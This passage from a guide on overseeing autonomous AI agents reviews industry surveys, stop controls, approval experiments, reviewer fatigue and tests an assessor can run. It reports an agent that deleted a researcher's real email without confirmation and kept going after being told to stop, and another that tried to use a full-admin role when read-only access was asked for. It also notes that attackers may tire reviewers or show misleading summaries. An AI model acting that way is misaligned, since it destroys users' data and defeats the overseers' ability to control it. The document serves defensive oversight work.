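| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with a person approving certain actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work, such as initiating payments, within a year, so an agent that pays suppliers by itself would be unusual at these firms.

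A June survey by the Cloud Security Alliance seems to contradict this. It found that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys may define autonomy differently, since an agent that acts within fixed rules could count as autonomous in only one of them. The alliance is an industry body whose corporate members include security vendors, so the regulators' figures deserve more weight.

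The regulators' survey also relies on firms' own reports. Although 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about half reported reviewing them periodically. According to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about security, and only 24% said they understood their third-party systems in depth. A firm that relies on such assurances without understanding the system may never have tried to make its agent break a limit.

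### Stop controls in the products themselves

Deployers depend heavily on the software around the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that teams made agents reliable through the design of the whole system more than through better algorithms. A company that buys its agent has to work with the controls the product offers.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the features of 30 prominent agent products as of 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had none, although their agents run autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A shop with a purchasing agent and a refund agent on such a platform would have to interrupt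 its refunds to stop a bad order, so the employee on duty might hesitate.

Only nine products had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users once they had reached a rate limit, so a company that wanted to enforce a budget would have to track usage itself.

The index covers what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A product may therefore have an undocumented stop button, or a documented one that does not work. The products may also have changed in the past year.

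### How often people approve, and what they miss

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of how well users review requests, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The override rate in Singapore's framework has the same weakness, since a low rate could result from either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer.

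Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI classifier that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

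Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and a developer working on a real product might be more careful. But lower stakes don't explain why the testers got worse during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but that would not do much about tiredness.

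An independent experiment found better, though still not good, results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. In August 2026, each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

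| How the permissions worked | Requests beyond the task that people approved |
|---|---|
| The person decided on all 18 actions | 40% |
| A model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the person | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 67% |

In the second group, the model correctly picked out all seven actions for review, but people still approved nearly half of them. In the third group, people could ban whole categories of action in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes when asked. This result is less certain because Yan added participants to the third group without random assignment. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so asking reviewers whether their oversight works is not a useful test.

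Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because they read plain descriptions of each action and seven of the 18 requests were out of bounds. In the coding experiment, one dangerous command appeared among many ordinary ones. A company's approval queue is more like the coding experiment because bad requests are usually rare.

Attackers may try to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An approval request should therefore take the amount, supplier and delivery address from the order itself, not from the agent's description of it.

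### How oversight changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study of Claude Code users, Anthropic measured how often people let the agent run without approving any actions by hand. The Decoder reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the increase may reflect users setting it up the way they prefer.

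Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and intervening. That can work well for a developer at a screen, but not for a purchasing agent that runs overnight with nobody watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

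Many users remove the checkpoints altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. The same manager may read requests much less carefully before a deadline than in a quiet week.

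When an agent asks for approval also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections must come from people who simply want a different plan, so the 39% figure does not measure how many mistakes users catch. It does suggest that people read plans, which is a reason to require approval at that stage.

### The review load of 400 requests a day

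Suppose a larger company has a purchasing agent that makes 400 requests a day, and a proper review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, more than one person can do in a day. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to decide on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, one person could decide on all 400 requests in 53 minutes, but would do little checking of each one.

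Suppose also that 60 of the 400 requests are for more than EUR 200, and that ten of the 400 are mistakes, including three above EUR 200. The company could require human approval for every request, require it only for requests above EUR 200, or check a random 5% of requests afterwards.

| Method | Requests reviewed | Time per day | Mistakes that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 400 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 10 |
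| Approve above EUR 200 | 60 | 2 hours | 3 |
| Sample 5% afterwards | 20 | 40 minutes | 0.5 on average |

The safety of requiring human approval for every action depends on the reviewer staying alert. If reviewers caught mistakes at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, between 5% and 17%, they would stop about one of the ten. Purchases are easier to understand than code, so the real rate may well be higher. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second nominally has more oversight but a worse outcome, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

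A threshold keeps the queue short enough to read, but it misses all seven small mistakes and any large purchase that the agent splits into small orders. Because it measures risk only by price, a EUR 30 order that sends an employee's home address to an unknown seller would also go through without review.

Sampling misses most individual mistakes and finds the others only after they have happened. With ten mistakes among 400 requests, there is a 60% chance that a sample of 20 contains none of them. Sampling is much better at finding recurring errors. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times a day, the chance that seven daily samples all miss it is only about 3%. A week's delay is acceptable if the agent is ordering overpriced toner, which the company can return, but not if it is sending rejection emails.

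The company could combine the two methods by approving the 60 larger requests and sampling 5% of the other 340. That makes 77 reviews a day, or about two and a half hours of work. It should also require approval for irreversible actions regardless of price, and keep the monthly spending cap, which limits the total cost of small mistakes that nobody sees.

An automated reviewer could check all 400 requests without fatigue, but Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. These figures are for coding, so a company would need its own test for purchases. The outcome also depends on how flagged requests are handled. In Yan's second group, people reviewed the flagged requests and approved 46% of those that went beyond the task. Blocking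 flagged requests by default would have stopped all seven.

### An agent that deleted real email

Yan recounts an incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation, and continued after she told it to stop.

Least privilege would have been the most useful limit here. An agent that sorts email may need to read and label messages, but it rarely needs to delete them permanently. If the researcher had connected the agent through an account without that permission, the mail server would have refused every deletion. If the task required deletions, the platform could have held each one for approval, which the six security agencies recommend before an agent deletes critical records. The researcher asked for an approval checkpoint only in the prompt.

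A stop control would have helped less, because somebody has to notice the first deletions before using it. Evidence so far suggests that telling a model to stop is less dependable than a halt enforced outside the model.

Anthropic describes a similar case at its own company in which an enforced check worked. Someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

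### Tests an assessor can run

An assessor should test a copy of the system, with dummy suppliers and no real money, and then check that the live system has the same settings. *AgentStripes* (2026), a model for grading how well organisations control their agents, includes useful criteria, such as whether mechanisms outside the prompt enforce the agent's limits and whether an emergency stop ends the work in progress.

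To test the scope limit, the assessor asks the agent to do something the company's documents forbid, such as changing a supplier's bank details. As with the EUR 510 chair, the assessor should then bypass the model and send the change directly to the supplier database, using the agent's credentials. The database should reject the change and log the attempt, and the person responsible should receive an alert. The assessor should repeat this with the credentials of any sub-agents, which may have broader permissions than anyone realised.

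To test the monthly spending limit of EUR 20,000, the assessor sets the recorded total to EUR 19,800 and submits two orders of EUR 150 at the same time. Exactly one should succeed. If both do, the system is checking the balance without reserving the money. The assessor then restarts the agent and submits the rejected order again to check that the restart has not reset the total.

A good way to test the model budget is to give the agent a task with no solution, such as finding a product that no supplier sells. The assessor records which cap ended the run and how far the cost exceeded it, then checks whether the scheduler restarts the task with a new budget.

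Where people approve the agent's requests, the assessor can test these reviewers much as Anthropic did, by adding 20 deliberately bad requests to the queue at different times of day over a month. Approving a test request must not place a real order. The company should tell reviewers that such tests happen, which is fairer and may keep them more alert. If reviewers catch all 20, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of similar requests. If they catch only eight, the company should stop treating approval as a main safeguard and tighten the agent's permissions.

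To test the stop control, the assessor starts a long task with several sub-agents running and more jobs in the queue, then triggers an alarm without warning the employee on duty. The assessor records when the alarm went off, when the employee used the stop control, and when the agent's last action reached an outside system. If these times were 2:00, 2:11 and 2:13 a.m., the employee took 11 minutes to use the control and the software took two more to stop the agent, so the company should improve its on-call arrangements before it pays for a faster stop button. In those 13 minutes, an agent that makes 50 requests an hour would have made about 11 more, while one that acts every second would have taken 780 actions. The assessor should check again half an hour later, in case a queued job has restarted the agent.
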